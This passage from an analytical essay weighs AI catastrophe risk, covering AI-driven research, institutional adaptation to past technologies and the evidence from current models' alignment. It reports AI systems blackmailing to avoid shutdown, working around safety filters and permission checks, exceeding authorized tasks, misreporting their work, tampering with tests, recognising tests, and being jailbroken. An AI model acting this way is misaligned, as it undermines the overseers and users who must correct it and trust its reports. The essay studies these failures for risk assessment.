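The essay's own account of speed limits partly supports this objection. Progress is fastest where a system can generate its own practice and mistakes do little harm, as when AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. Much AI research meets these conditions, since a program can test whether a change to a small model improves it. But large training runs are expensive, and many questions about whether a system is useful or safe can't be tested automatically.

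The laboratories report rapid growth in their internal use of AI. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. Even if the ratings are too generous, the change is far larger than the four-point rise in use among US firms over a similar period.

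OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

In a September 2026 note replying to Anthropic's figures, Narayanan argued that handing tasks to AI is different from automating the whole research process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. Many software teams already have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need people, and the benefits to users are unclear. He expects the same in research, where AI may do the tasks people can specify, but people will still have to connect the tasks and decide what is worth doing. He also noted that Anthropic's chart still showed 0% for fully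 autonomous work.

His group's tests point to further weaknesses in AI agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Narayanan gives this evidence little weight in his reply, because AI might overcome these limitations soon.

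His more basic reply is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better successors that then do the same. He and Kapoor do not expect this to lead to superintelligence, because AI would still need things that a better design cannot supply. In the joint statement they say that strong AGI will have to learn from a feedback loop with the real world, which limits how fast anyone can build it. A reader commented that sensors, deployed AI systems and people's online activity already supply enormous amounts of feedback. That objection is reasonable, especially for a company with more than a billion users, but chat records may teach a system little about running a factory or testing a drug.

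Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026). He calculates that AI's effect on its own improvement would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that the available data are poor and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. His argument counts against a sudden explosion, but fast progress without an explosion could also make AI dangerous.

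Narayanan and Kapoor's replies make a sudden leap less likely but don't rule it out, as they acknowledge. In a footnote to the guide, they say that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In the joint statement, they agree that their view would have failed if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. At the time, the three *AI 2027* authors' median dates for strong AGI were between 2030 and 2035.

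The joint statement also narrows the dispute about safety. Both sides agree that nobody has solved alignment, that AI systems will remain misaligned in ways that tests often miss, and that nobody should yet let AI control critical systems. They also agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and might be catastrophic. They disagree about whether other controls would be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these to help manage advanced AI, whereas the *AI 2027* side expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

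A low estimate based on the normal-technology argument therefore depends on the premise that strong AGI will not arrive soon. Suppose a reader accepts the whole argument but gives strong AGI a 10% chance of arriving within a decade, and puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% if it does. That reader's overall estimate must be at least 1%, however safe the world would be otherwise. To lower it to 0.1% without changing the 10% risk from strong AGI, the reader would have to be at least 99% confident that strong AGI will not arrive within the decade.

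Narayanan thinks the point at which people leave the research process is critical. As long as people have enough chances to inspect and redirect the research, he thinks more capable AI need not be less safe, but a closed loop in which AI builds its own successors could break that control. He thinks regulating such loops is more important and practical than regulating how much computing power a company uses. A regulator would have to notice a loop closing inside a private company and act soon after. At Anthropic, the share of research led by AI rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

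## How fast institutions have adapted to earlier technologies

The regulator Narayanan has in mind would have only months to act. Many low estimates depend on a broader assumption that governments, companies and professional bodies will deal with the dangers of AI before any of them becomes a catastrophe. If that assumption is wrong, it could undermine all of these estimates at once. The history of earlier technologies offers a partial test, as long as we distinguish between institutions that adapted in time and those that adapted only eventually.

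### Six technologies

| Technology | First wide use | First recognized serious harm | First binding rules | Measurable fall in harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (US) | 1910s | 1900s; over 1,000 deaths in 1909 | 1901 (one state's speed limit); 1966 (federal safety standards) | Deaths per mile from about 1910; total deaths after 1972 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1945 | 1946 (US law); 1963 (treaty banning tests above ground) | Fallout after 1963; number of warheads after the mid-1980s |
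| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1930s | 1985 (predicted in 1974) | 1975 (one US state); 1978 (US); 1989 (worldwide treaty) | After about 2000 |
| Recombinant DNA | Mid-1970s, in laboratories | None | 1976 (conditions on US research funding) | No harm to reduce |
| Privately traded derivatives | 1980s | 1998; worldwide crisis in 2008 | 2010 (US) | No agreed measure |
| Social media | About 2008 | Mid-2010s, with no agreed date | 2017 (Germany) | None clearly shown |

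Several of these dates are matters of judgment, and the date of the first rule can mislead. Connecticut limited cars to 12 miles an hour in cities and 15 elsewhere in 1901, when the country had fewer than 15,000 motor vehicles, according to *Setting Speed Limits*, a Connecticut history page. But a dozen states still had no speed limit in 1930, and 28 did not require a driver's license, according to *Connecticut enacts first speed limit law*. Missouri began licensing drivers in 1903 but did not examine them until 1952, as a government table, *Year of First State Driver License Law and First Driver Examination* (1997), shows.

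Congress did not authorize federal safety standards for vehicles and highways until 1966. The annual figures in the Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026) add up to about 1.5 million American traffic deaths by the end of 1965.

CDC's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* credits the 1966 federal traffic safety laws with rapid results. Manufacturers added head rests and shatter-resistant windshields, road builders added guardrails, and death rates were falling by 1970. But the laws may only have restored an earlier trend. Deaths per mile driven fell by about 3.4% a year from 1925 to 1961 without federal standards, rose slightly until 1966, and then fell by about 3.5% a year until 2002.

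Total traffic deaths nevertheless kept rising until 1972, when they reached 55,600, because Americans drove more each year. Like driving, AI could become safer per use and still kill more people each year if its use grows faster than its safety improves.

### Rules that came before the harm

Biologists acted early on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. By the summer of 1973, researchers had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Some colleagues feared that such experiments could create new diseases. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* recounts what followed. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a pause in the research, and scientists everywhere observed it. Participants at a February 1975 conference in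 Asilomar, California, agreed that work could resume under strict conditions, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in July 1976.

The guidelines required stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The riskiest needed airlocks and protective clothing, and some required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law, but the NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold its money. The episode shows that scientists can agree to pause. But researchers concluded within a few years that the dangers were minimal, so it doesn't show whether the precautions would have contained a serious hazard.

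In 1974, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina correctly warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators, were damaging the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Oregon banned CFCs in aerosol sprays in June 1975, according to the Royal Society of Chemistry, and the federal government banned them as aerosol propellants in 1978. No total ban followed, partly because substitutes were hard to find, as EBSCO's *Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone* explains. The CFC market began growing again in the 1980s, according to a University at Albany timeline.

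British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later, and it came into force in January 1989, as UNEP's *Ozone Timeline* records. The original treaty would not have been enough, because it only halved the production of certain CFCs by 1998. Governments agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993). Developing countries had until 2010.

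Even this response will take most of a century to work. According to a scientist quoted by NASA, ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have declined by only about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the hole appeared. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025) gives 2066 as the expected recovery date there. The hole's size in any one year is a poor measure of progress. The World Meteorological Organization (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because of unusual winds.

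### Rules that came after the harm

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a company's debt. US regulators oversaw derivatives traded on exchanges from the 1930s, but in 1981 financial firms began to trade them privately, outside that system. By 1998, the assets underlying these private contracts were worth about $80 trillion, according to *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (Gensler, 2010). When he testified, Gensler was head of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives.

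In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, proposed to reconsider whether over-the-counter derivatives needed regulation. A few months later, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which had used them heavily, came close to collapse, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged a rescue by other banks. Congress had a warning from a regulator and a failure that had done limited damage, but in 2000 it passed a law confirming that the contracts were exempt.

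Credit default swaps, a kind of derivative, grew from just under $10 trillion in 2004 to about $60 trillion at the end of 2007. The seller of a swap receives regular payments and has to compensate the buyer if a borrower defaults. The insurance company AIG sold swaps on packages of risky mortgages, which tended to fail together, and taxpayers had to commit $180 billion when AIG could not meet its obligations in 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required many swaps to go through clearinghouses, which stand between buyer and seller. The Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* adds that firms had to report every trade.

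The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 financial crisis, concluded that the crisis was avoidable. It found that regulators had the power to act in many areas and chose not to use it. It also criticized the belief that self-preservation would keep large firms from taking fatal risks. The normal-technology thesis relies on a similar incentive for businesses to keep AI under control. Bankers had the same reason to be careful, but they earned large profits for years before their mistakes cost them anything.

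Nuclear weapons caused serious harm on the first day they were used in war. The US Congress put atomic energy under civilian control in 1946, but the treaty against testing above ground did not come until 1963, and the number of warheads kept rising until the mid-1980s. Limits had to come from the governments that owned the weapons, and each feared falling behind a rival. Governments are in much the same position with military AI.

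Social media has the least settled record. Facebook reached 100 million users in 2008, and Germany passed a law in 2017 requiring large platforms to remove clearly illegal posts quickly. The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full since 2024. Researchers still disagree about how much the platforms harm teenagers, for example, so nobody can say convincingly whether such rules have reduced that harm.

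### Why some responses were faster

Visible harm helped in the ozone case. Governments took only partial measures in the eleven years after the first warning, but they agreed on a treaty two years after scientists reported the hole. Everybody could also see the deaths from cars, but that was not enough. Regulators could not see much of the danger from derivatives because the contracts were private. The commission found that the New York Fed was still asking about Lehman Brothers' derivatives a month before the bank collapsed.

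A technology is also easier to regulate when it has few producers and a good substitute. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and their customers would accept another chemical that kept refrigerators cold. The car had no comparable substitute. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, which should make regulation easier, but there may be no safer product that does everything a powerful model does. Freely downloadable models also add producers and users who would be hard to regulate.

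An existing regulator can save years if it has authority and the will to use it. The NIH had a committee, a budget and researchers who were used to following its advice. The CFTC also had expertise, but Congress overruled it. AI companies pay for their own research, so no government agency has as much influence over them as the NIH had over biologists.

The speed of the technology's growth also mattered. The total distance driven in the United States doubled about every two years between 1900 and 1910, but only about every 14 years between 1946 and 1966, so Congress wrote its safety laws for a technology that had become fairly stable. Credit default swaps doubled about every 14 months between 2004 and 2007, and regulators did not catch up before the financial crisis.

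The uneven record of institutions weakens the case for treating their adaptation as a single safeguard against AI catastrophe. The United States tightened its rules on CFCs in 1990 but exempted private derivatives from most regulation in 2000, so success with one danger did not carry over to the other. A forecaster who relies on institutions to prevent engineered pandemics, autonomous weapons disasters, nuclear escalation and loss of control needs them to succeed four times. If each success has a 90% chance and the four are independent, the chance of all four is only 66%. It would be higher if they all depended on the competence of the same governments, but then a failure at one would make failure at the others more likely.

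### Disasters missing from the record

A list of past technologies cannot include any that wiped out humanity, because no one would be left to write the list. If the risk of a civilization-ending nuclear war had been 1% a year since 1945, humanity would still have had a 44% chance of reaching 2026 without one. At 2% a year, the chance would have been 19%. Eighty-one years of survival are therefore compatible with quite a high risk. Historians can also exist only in worlds that survived, so they would find an unbroken record of survival whether the risk had been high or low.

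This problem is less serious for a catastrophe as the forecasters define it. A war that killed 10% of humanity would leave billions of people to record it, so the fact that none has happened is real evidence. But few technologies could have killed that many people, and institutions' success with the others is weak evidence about those few.

The opposite bias makes institutions look worse than they are. A prevented disaster leaves nothing for historians to count, while a failure like the 2008 crisis gets an official inquiry. People also tend to study technologies that caused trouble, including the six in the table.

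Scientists can sometimes estimate what a rule prevented. The 2026 ozone hole reached 10.5 million square miles. According to Paul Newman, a scientist quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), it could have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances were still at their 2000 peak. He can estimate this because researchers understand the chemistry. Nobody has an equivalent model for recombinant DNA, where the guidelines may have prevented an accident or may have been unnecessary. AI is closer to recombinant DNA than to ozone, so if no catastrophe occurs by 2040, people will probably still disagree about whether regulation was the reason.

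### How quickly AI laws have come

Governments began regulating AI early compared with the cases in the table. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. The proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, so legislators added them during the negotiations. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Companies had binding duties within three years of ChatGPT's release, which is about as long as biologists waited for the NIH guidelines.

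The EU has delayed other parts of the Act. An amendment moved the duties for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay therefore matters more for discrimination and faulty products than for a pandemic or loss of control, which the rules for general-purpose models address more directly. Still, the EU has so far amended its AI deadlines to push them back, unlike the governments that brought the Montreal Protocol's deadlines forward.

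In the United States, most binding rules come from the states. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in discriminatory ways, though the Illinois law has little to do with catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most capable models, takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

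At the federal level, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on September 29, 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but the accord is voluntary. The biologists' pause was also voluntary and meant giving up months of research, but the companies have much more money at stake.

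Governments also have faster tools than legislation. The US order of June 2026 that suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models needed no new law. Such emergency powers could shorten the delay considerably if officials recognized the danger in time.

### Measuring the delay in doublings

A five-year delay matters more for a technology that changes quickly. One way to allow for this is to count how many times AI capability, measured by METR's time horizon, doubled during the delay. The count uses METR's separate doubling times for the periods before and since the start of 2024.

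The European Commission published its proposal on April 21, 2021, and gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026.

| Period | Length | Doubling time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 to December 2023 | 32.3 months | 7.6 months | 4.2 |
| January 2024 to August 2026 | 31 months | 4 months | 7.8 |
| Total | 63.3 months | | 12 |

Twelve doublings multiply the horizon by about 4,000. If a model could do 16-hour tasks in August 2026, this trend implies that models could do 14-second tasks when the Commission made its proposal. Applying today's doubling time of four months to the whole period would instead give about 16 doublings, an increase of nearly 60,000-fold. The postponement of some high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027 will add another four doublings if the current pace continues.

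Measured in doublings, the AI Act was no slower than car regulation. The distance Americans drove each year doubled about 13 times between 1900 and the federal safety laws of 1966. But those laws then had time to work, and total road deaths peaked six years later, after less than half of another doubling. At AI's current pace, time horizons would double 18 times in six years. The two measures are not equivalent, because twice as much driving creates roughly twice as many chances of a crash, but nobody knows how much more dangerous a model becomes when its time horizon doubles.

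A rule may also stay useful as the technology changes. A duty to test every new AI model before release would apply at any level of capability, unlike Connecticut's 1901 speed limit of 12 miles an hour, which suited few later cars. The EU's AI Act identifies the most powerful models partly by a threshold for the computation used to train them, which the European Commission can change without a new law. The doublings are most a problem for rules whose tests or safeguards assume a particular level of ability, and for regulators whose staff gained their experience with much weaker systems.

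Institutions eventually responded to all six technologies, but for four of them the main rules came after serious harm. Credit default swaps were the only one of the six that grew at close to AI's pace, and institutions failed to control them in time. This record gives some reason to expect institutions to adapt when early accidents are small and larger ones don't become possible for years. It doesn't justify 95% confidence that they would stop a danger whose first serious accident might be a catastrophe.

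## Alignment inferred from the behaviour of current language models

Proponents of alignment by default expect AI systems to reliably do what people intend, and their main evidence is the behavior of today's language models. If they are right, institutions would have fewer failures to catch, and people would be unlikely to lose control of AI even where governments are slow to act.

### The argument as an induction

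Language models learn human concepts and norms from their training text, so developers do not have to define "harm" or "honesty" for them. Further training makes the models mostly helpful. When a model misbehaves, its developer finds the fault and reduces it. Developers will train more capable models in a similar way, so those models should behave similarly. Anyone can check most of this against existing models, but a low estimate of risk depends on the claim about future models, which is a prediction.

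Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope gave a confident version of the argument in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They pointed out that developers can read and adjust every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a human brain. They also argued that models learn human values early because those values appear in so much of what people write. Their critic Byrnes reports in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. That is more than twice the XPT superforecasters' median of 0.38% for this century.

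Pope had also argued against the idea of a "sharp left turn", in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable and its behavior departs from human values. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* reports that his essay on the subject won a $50,000 prize in September 2023. People who fear such a turn often compare it to how quickly humans advanced. Pope replied that humans advanced quickly once they could pass knowledge between generations, whereas AI systems already train on that accumulated knowledge.

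AI companies now use the induction in their own safety arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that experience with earlier Anthropic models makes severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment unlikely in the new ones. Anthropic supports this with evidence from training processes designed to be adversarial, from how it trained the new models, and from tests of those models. It also lists as a limitation that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would undermine the induction.

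A good record cannot justify very high confidence without such additional evidence. If a process has succeeded *n* times out of *n* and an observer knows nothing else about it, Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next attempt will succeed. This probability reaches 98% after 48 successes. After ten well-behaved generations of models, the rule would give a 92% chance that the next generation behaves well, but only a 52% chance that the next ten all do.

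### Why good behavior may be weak evidence

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, accepts most of the premises but rejects the conclusion. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) calls most current models "pretty well aligned". He would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a median person would want.

Hubinger doubts that the behaviour of current language models is much evidence about harder cases. His post uses Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, on which solving alignment might be like building a steam engine, running the Apollo program, or settling P versus NP, a famous open problem in mathematics. If developers only have to train away faults that they can easily detect, Hubinger thinks the problem is at the steam-engine level and expects them to succeed. But he sees little evidence against the Apollo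 level, because developers would have met the easy faults first in either case.

The disagreement is partly about how well a pessimist should have expected current models to behave. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that aligning much more capable AI will be hard. If current models had a 90% chance of behaving this well if alignment is easy and an 80% chance if it is hard, their good behavior lowers the probability that it is hard only to 47%. If the second chance were only 30%, the same evidence would lower that probability to 25%. Hubinger's argument supports a figure closer to 80% than to 30%. Someone who thinks that hard alignment problems would already have produced obviously hostile models should use a lower one.

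Early in 2024, Hubinger gave a 5–10% chance that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, would by itself produce catastrophic misalignment. He has since lowered that to 1–5%, because larger models have remained predictors and have not become agents with goals of their own. In 2024 he also gave a 10–15% chance of catastrophe from later training that brings out a misaligned "persona", or character the model can imitate, and 20–25% from long training on tasks in the world. If the three threats were independent, the probability that at least one is catastrophic would have been 32–43% in 2024. His revision would lower it only to 29–39%, because it concerns the threat he already considered least likely.

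### Long training on tasks

Hubinger worries most about reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on tasks that last for months, such as running a company. Money and influence help with almost any long project, so the training would reward models for acquiring them. It would also favor models that pursue goals consistently over long periods. Such a model could have a reason to behave well during training just to keep its goals from being changed before release. Once it did so, rewards for good results would no longer tend to change its goals, because it would already be producing those results.

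Hubinger thinks developers have done too little of this training to test the prediction. He gives Vending-Bench, a test of how well a model runs a business, as an example of a task that would encourage power-seeking if developers trained on it.

Training on shorter tasks has already had unintended effects. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave (2025) cites controlled experiments in which models trained on a company's real coding tasks learned to sabotage alignment research. Hubinger links this kind of result to reward hacking, in which a model collects a reward without doing the work, for example by tampering with the tests that grade its code. Cheating on programming tasks led to much worse behavior in other settings.

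These experiments are evidence against the idea that good behavior spreads automatically from one kind of task to another. They also give optimists some support, because researchers noticed the problem and found a partial remedy, inoculation prompting. The developer tells the model during training that the shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it does not teach the model to break rules in general.

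### More autonomy

An agent that can run programs and send messages has many more opportunities to do damage on its own than a model that only answers questions. In tests in 2025, models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four further failures in frontier models acting as autonomous agents: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabeling data and coaching whistleblowers. The results show that capable models can still fail in these ways, but not how often they do so in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios.

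Monitoring real work gives a better idea of how often models misbehave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks. In some cases it overstated what the user had authorized, and very rarely it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

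That is some of the best evidence for the induction, because it comes from real use of a very capable model. But monitoring counts only the cases it detects, and even a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 1,000 cases in ten million outputs. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm a single case can do, which grows with the access people give the agent.

### Models that recognize tests

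Developers learn about a model's behavior mainly by testing it, so they need it to behave the same way when it isn't being tested. Anthropic looks for awareness of testing in a model's internal states as well as in what it writes. An investigator uses tools to read those states, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) collects the percentages of audit transcripts that scored 6 or more: 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

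These percentages don't show whether the model behaved better or worse because of the test. cheema criticizes Anthropic for publishing almost nothing on the direction or size of the effect for Mythos 5.2. There is some evidence from an older model. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Claude Opus 4.6* that some kinds of misaligned behavior increased modestly when Anthropic suppressed that model's awareness of being tested.

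Suppose a model never misbehaves in the 36% of transcripts where awareness of the test affects its choices, and that the other 64% show how it would behave in real use. Its true rate of misbehavior is then 1/0.64, or about 1.6 times the measured rate. If the share is 43% instead of 36%, the factor is about 1.8. A correction of that size would not weaken the induction much. However, a model that misbehaved only when it was sure nobody was testing it could pass every test, and no such factor would correct for that.

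Hubinger expects models to get better at hiding misalignment. The misaligned personas that researchers have found so far often state their bad intentions in their written reasoning, and he thinks behavior such as blackmail comes from personas resembling the AI villains of fiction. A weak model gains little by imitating a superintelligence, because it imitates one badly. As models become more capable, he argues, training will favor personas based on how a real superintelligence would behave, and a misaligned persona of this kind would be much harder to catch.

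### Work that people cannot check

A developer can correct a fault only after recognizing it. Hubinger thinks people can still recognize faults in current models by reading what the models have done, sometimes with another model's help when the record is long. But supervisors might miss flaws in the work of a system much more capable than they are. Training would then reward work that looks good, without anyone knowing how often it is good.

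Researchers cannot test this directly, because they would need to know the right answer to judge the model. They can approximate a test by building "model organisms", which are models with a planted fault, and checking whether supervisors who do not know about the fault can find it. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* explains that such models let researchers measure success and failure. The method's weakness is that a planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises on its own.

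The usual optimistic answer is to have AI do the alignment research before these problems arrive. Hubinger supports the plan but doesn't think it is enough. People would first need to trust the AI doing the research, which may already require solving part of the problem. They would also need to understand the hard questions well enough to judge its answers, and a race between companies might leave too little time. He prefers to supplement the plan with interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. He argues that a more capable model can get better at acting aligned during a test, but will not clearly get better at doing so without thinking about the test.

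### Better audits and a higher risk rating

The measured behavior of recent Claude models has mostly improved, which supports the induction in one respect. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioral audit. The audit consists of roughly 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). The new model was much less likely than other recent models to exceed its instructions or take actions that are hard to reverse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low".

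That rating was "very low" until August 2026. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised it because of recent incidents during cybersecurity tests. The table also draws on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, its April risk update for Mythos Preview, and *Section 4a*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview system card.

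| Model | Date in 2026 | Measured alignment | Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Best of any Anthropic model released so far | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Opus 5 | July | Best audit result so far | Very low |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | Slightly worse than Opus 5 | Low |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | Best audit result so far | Low |

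A model can behave better than its predecessor and still pose a greater risk, because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. If serious misbehavior becomes half as frequent but each case does three times as much harm, the expected harm rises by 50%. The Mythos Preview card, as quoted in *Section 4a*, described that model as Anthropic's best aligned and probably also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that capabilities are improving faster than alignment techniques, so the lack of a disaster so far only modestly offsets the growing danger.

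The audit's size also limits what it can show. Even a model that passed all 2,000 scenarios could, at the usual 95% confidence level, fail up to about one in 670 scenarios of the same kind. The audit gives no such limit for unfamiliar situations. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a good result, although two outside groups, METR and Frontier Design, also tested Opus 5.5 before its release. The company acknowledges that its alignment testing still has limits.

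### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

A new model can behave worse than its predecessor. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it went beyond its authorized tasks without checking with the user.

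The regression may be a side effect of making the model more persistent. Users want an agent that gets past obstacles, but a permission check can be one of them. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to "model laziness" (stopping before a task is complete), but it sometimes used outside tools or services even when that could be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying within permitted limits.

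Optimists can reply that OpenAI found the faults before release and acted on them, as the induction assumes developers will. OpenAI will keep the underlying model, investigate the cause and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behavior, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. If that works, it will show that developers can still repair such faults. But the same training could teach a model to avoid only the violations its developers can detect.

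In a report on misalignment quoted by Engadget, OpenAI doubted that the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. That doubt is hard to reconcile with near-certainty that the successors to current models will be safe.

### From 98% confidence to 80%

For this defeater, *s* in the formula for the overall estimate is the probability that the induction holds for much more capable AI. Suppose the risk of catastrophe from misalignment is 0.1% if the induction holds. The risk if it fails is much less certain, so the table uses three illustrative values.

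| Risk if the induction fails | Estimate at 98% confidence | Estimate at 80% confidence | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.14% | 0.48% | 3.5 times |
| 10% | 0.30% | 2.08% | 7 times |
| 30% | 0.70% | 6.08% | 8.7 times |

In the middle row, the calculation at 98% is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 10% = 0.298%. At 80%, it is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.08%. Someone who expects people to contain a misbehaving system, as the superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's premises did, might choose the 2% row, where the estimate still more than triples between 98% and 80%.

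Small doubts are enough to lower confidence from 98% to about 80%. If long training, autonomy, uncheckable work and recognition of tests each had an independent 5% chance of invalidating the inference from current models, the probability that it holds would be 0.95⁴, or 81%. To keep 98% confidence, a forecaster would have to put each chance at about 0.5%. The evidence from 2026 does not seem strong enough to justify such a low figure, since the newest models recognize tests more often and one company has just shelved a model that behaved worse than its predecessor.

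### Deliberate misuse

Even someone fully confident in the induction would still have to account for the risk that people use AI to do harm. Opus 5.5 had the best audit result of any Claude model, but in Anthropic's tests of agents it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in its products. Anthropic also treats Opus 5.5 as able to help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and relies on additional safeguards to prevent this.

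Such safeguards have to withstand people trying to defeat them. Gleave reported in 2025 that within a week of testing frontier models, testers had found universal jailbreaks, which are methods for getting around a model's refusals on almost any subject. He also warned that people are only as safe as the least safe model. Several countries now have companies at the frontier, and one company's careful training cannot stop a criminal from using another company's model.

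A low total estimate therefore also needs a premise about misuse and war, for example that physical obstacles will stop anyone from making a pandemic weapon. If misuse and war add one percentage point, the estimate in the middle row becomes 1.3% at 98% confidence in the induction and 3.1% at 80%. Keeping the total at 0.3% while granting a 0.1% risk from misuse and war leaves 0.2% for misalignment. If the risk is 10% when the induction fails, that requires 99% confidence in the induction.

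## Iterative deployment and learning from small failures

The case for alignment by default assumes that developers will keep catching faults in time, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's policy of what it calls iterative deployment rests on the same assumption. The company releases AI systems in steps so that people can find and fix small failures before larger ones happen.

The approach depends on six conditions. A failure has to occur, somebody has to notice it, investigators have to trace it to its cause, and people have to survive it. The developer then has to fix the cause, and the fix has to keep working in stronger systems. The first condition is the easiest to count on, since LEAP's median expert thinks a smaller AI disaster is more likely than not by 2050.

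If the whole loop works, it reduces the risk from accidents, misuse and loss of control, so it may be a common-mode defeater. It offers less protection against war, because AI companies do not control how every army uses AI.

### OpenAI's case for releasing in steps

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat weak systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did when it first withheld GPT-2. The company now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. Developers can then learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety." OpenAI's earlier *Our approach to AI safety* also says that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI.

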